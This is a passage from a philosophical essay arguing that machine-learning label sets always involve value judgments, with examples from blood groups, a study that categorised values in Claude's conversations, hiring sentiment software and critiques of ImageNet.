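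This dispute is mostly about what happens once a label set exists. Sterkenburg treats the choice of outputs as part of formulating the problem, which comes before the learning algorithm infers anything. Johnson says that everyone in the debate accepts that values shape which problems people use machine learning to solve. Sterkenburg's criticism is a good reason to reject the claim that everything in machine learning reduces to social values, but it does not support the idea of a value-free label set. He ends by doubting that anyone can cleanly separate formulating a problem from designing the algorithm, which makes a neutral middle stage harder to find.

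### Divisions in nature

Some categories seem not to depend on anyone's values. Chemists can distinguish gold from lead without appealing to values, and a label set that mixed the two would be wrong whatever its author cared about. If nature has divisions of its own, evidence can sometimes show which categories are correct, contrary to the second premise.

Blood groups are a good test because they sort people into categories. The groups A, B, AB and O reflect a real difference between red cells. Adding the rhesus factor, which is equally real, gives eight groups. A hospital needs all eight because a patient who receives the wrong type can become seriously ill or die. Red cells differ in many other real ways, but hospitals do not match most of these differences before a routine transfusion because they seldom cause harm.

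The objection is partly right. Evidence can rule out many divisions, and ignoring it is a factual mistake. But nature contains more real divisions than any label set can use, so someone has to decide which ones matter. In a hospital, hardly anyone notices this judgment because everyone agrees that patients should survive. Evidence places fewer limits on social categories like "good employee", and as Hacking argued, people can also change in response to the categories others apply to them.

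### Categories drawn from data

A developer could try to avoid the choice by letting software find the categories. Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) did something close to this in *Values in the Wild*. They had a language model read about 308,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, and name the values in Claude's answers, such as "transparency" or "healthy boundaries". It found 3,307 different values, which software and another language model sorted into 266 groups, then 26, then five: practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal.

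Starting from data had advantages. Most existing lists of human values that the researchers examined did not cover analytical values like "logical coherence", which were common in Claude's answers. Rare entries such as "dominance", which a list written in advance could easily have left out, also helped the researchers find conversations in which users might have got around Claude's safeguards.

But people still made many of the decisions:

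- They defined a value as any consideration about what is good or desirable that guides an answer.
- They kept only conversations that called for subjective judgment, which was 44% of the original 700,000. Under their instructions, a question about how to design an app would count but a request to fix a faulty function would not.
- They told the model to name each value in one to four words.
- They included ordinary helpfulness, after debating whether to look only for more unusual values. "Helpfulness" then became the most common value, appearing in 23.4% of conversations.
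- They counted values that Claude merely implied, but for privacy reasons counted users' values only if users stated them. The model found no values for Claude in 1.4% of conversations and none for users in 54.9%.
- They fixed the number of levels at four and the number of top groups at five before the sorting began. Afterwards they reviewed every group and rewrote names that were unclear or inaccurate.

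The number of top groups affects what a reader concludes. Practical values came first, with 31.4% of all mentions, while social values had 21.4% and protective values 13.9%. If the researchers had asked for four groups and the software had merged social and protective values, the combined group would have come first with 35.3%, without any change in Claude's answers.

Some of these decisions were probably made for convenience, and Sterkenburg hesitates to call that kind of judgment a value. Others, such as the decision to protect users' privacy, were not. Huang and colleagues don't claim to have avoided judgment, and they publish their instructions to the model. When people checked a sample of 80 conversations, they accepted the values the model had found for Claude in 98.8% of cases. This is good evidence that the labels suit the conversations, but the check did not compare the five groups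 with any other way of grouping the values.

### Values in the purpose

Engineers sometimes say that the client supplies the values by setting a purpose, and that the categories then follow as a technical matter. The digit reader is the best case for this view. If a post office wants a machine to read numeric postcodes, the labels must include the digits 0 to 9. Almost the only remaining choice is whether to add an eleventh label, "illegible", and how often to use it. That depends on how the post office weighs misdirected letters against the staff time needed to read unclear postcodes.

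Few purposes are specific enough to determine which categories a system should use. *Demarcating value demarcation in ML* discusses software proposed for academic recruitment that labels the sentiment of sentences in job applications. The software labels "I am a highly motivated individual" as positive and "I am interested in a software development role" as neutral, and it gives each applicant an overall score. The aim of hiring suitable people does not imply that an enthusiastic tone should count in someone's favour. Whoever chose the labels added that judgment, which could put applicants from more reserved cultures at a disadvantage.

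A client could make the purpose more precise, perhaps by asking for "staff who write enthusiastically". The categories would then follow more directly, but only because the client had already made the choice otherwise left to the developer. The objection is still useful as advice, because people can argue about a specific, public purpose without reading any code.

Categories can also have effects beyond their purpose. Ratti and Russo argue in *Science and Values* that scientific concepts can promote certain values whatever the reason for adopting them. They mention that mainstream economists long excluded housewives' work from their definition of labour. An economist might have used that definition only because wages are easier to measure, but anyone relying on the resulting figures would still have seen no contribution from millions of women.

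### Values without arbitrariness

Even if all of this is right, some sets of categories can still be better than others. Blood groups involve a judgment about which harms to prevent, and they are excellent categories. Calling a label set value-laden means that its defenders should justify it with moral or practical reasons as well as evidence, and some reasons are much better than others.

*Demarcating value demarcation in ML* treats it as settled that machine learning involves values and asks which influences are legitimate. It proposes judging a system by how well it suits a particular use, including its users and their circumstances, as well as by its accuracy. It also mentions a test from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, who accepts values in research as long as they do not drive it to a predetermined conclusion.

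That test works well for label sets. Suppose a company records every customer complaint as either "resolved" or "withdrawn". It has no way to record that it failed to help someone, so the categories guarantee a flattering report. Adding "unresolved" would let the company record those failures, though the list would still not be free of values.

Critics of classification do not always make clear which of these faults they mean. In *Ethics and AI Classification*, Brown (2025) criticises Kate Crawford for this. Crawford co-wrote the critique of ImageNet and developed it in her book *Atlas of AI* (2021). Brown finds five arguments in her chapter on classification, and they are inconsistent about whether the problem can be solved.

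| Argument | Can developers solve the problem? |
|---|---|
| The labels are biased or badly chosen | Yes, by revising them |
| The labels reflect prejudice throughout society | Only if society changes too |
| Developers sort people as if they were things | Perhaps, by leaving people out or treating them differently |
| Classifying always exercises power | No |
| Turning things into data strips away their context and qualities | No |

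Brown concludes that Crawford mostly favours the argument about power, though she also treats ImageNet's repairs as progress. These positions are compatible if "solving the problem" can mean either removing every value judgment from a list of categories, which nobody can do, or removing particular ones, as ImageNet's developers could do with "loser". Crawford can support repairs if she means only that no list is neutral. But if she objects to the exercise of power itself, it is hard to see why one list would be better than another.

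Brown draws a partial solution from Crawford's own question about who gets to choose the categories. If identifiable people have the power to draw up a list, rules about who those people are could make the list fairer, though still not neutral.
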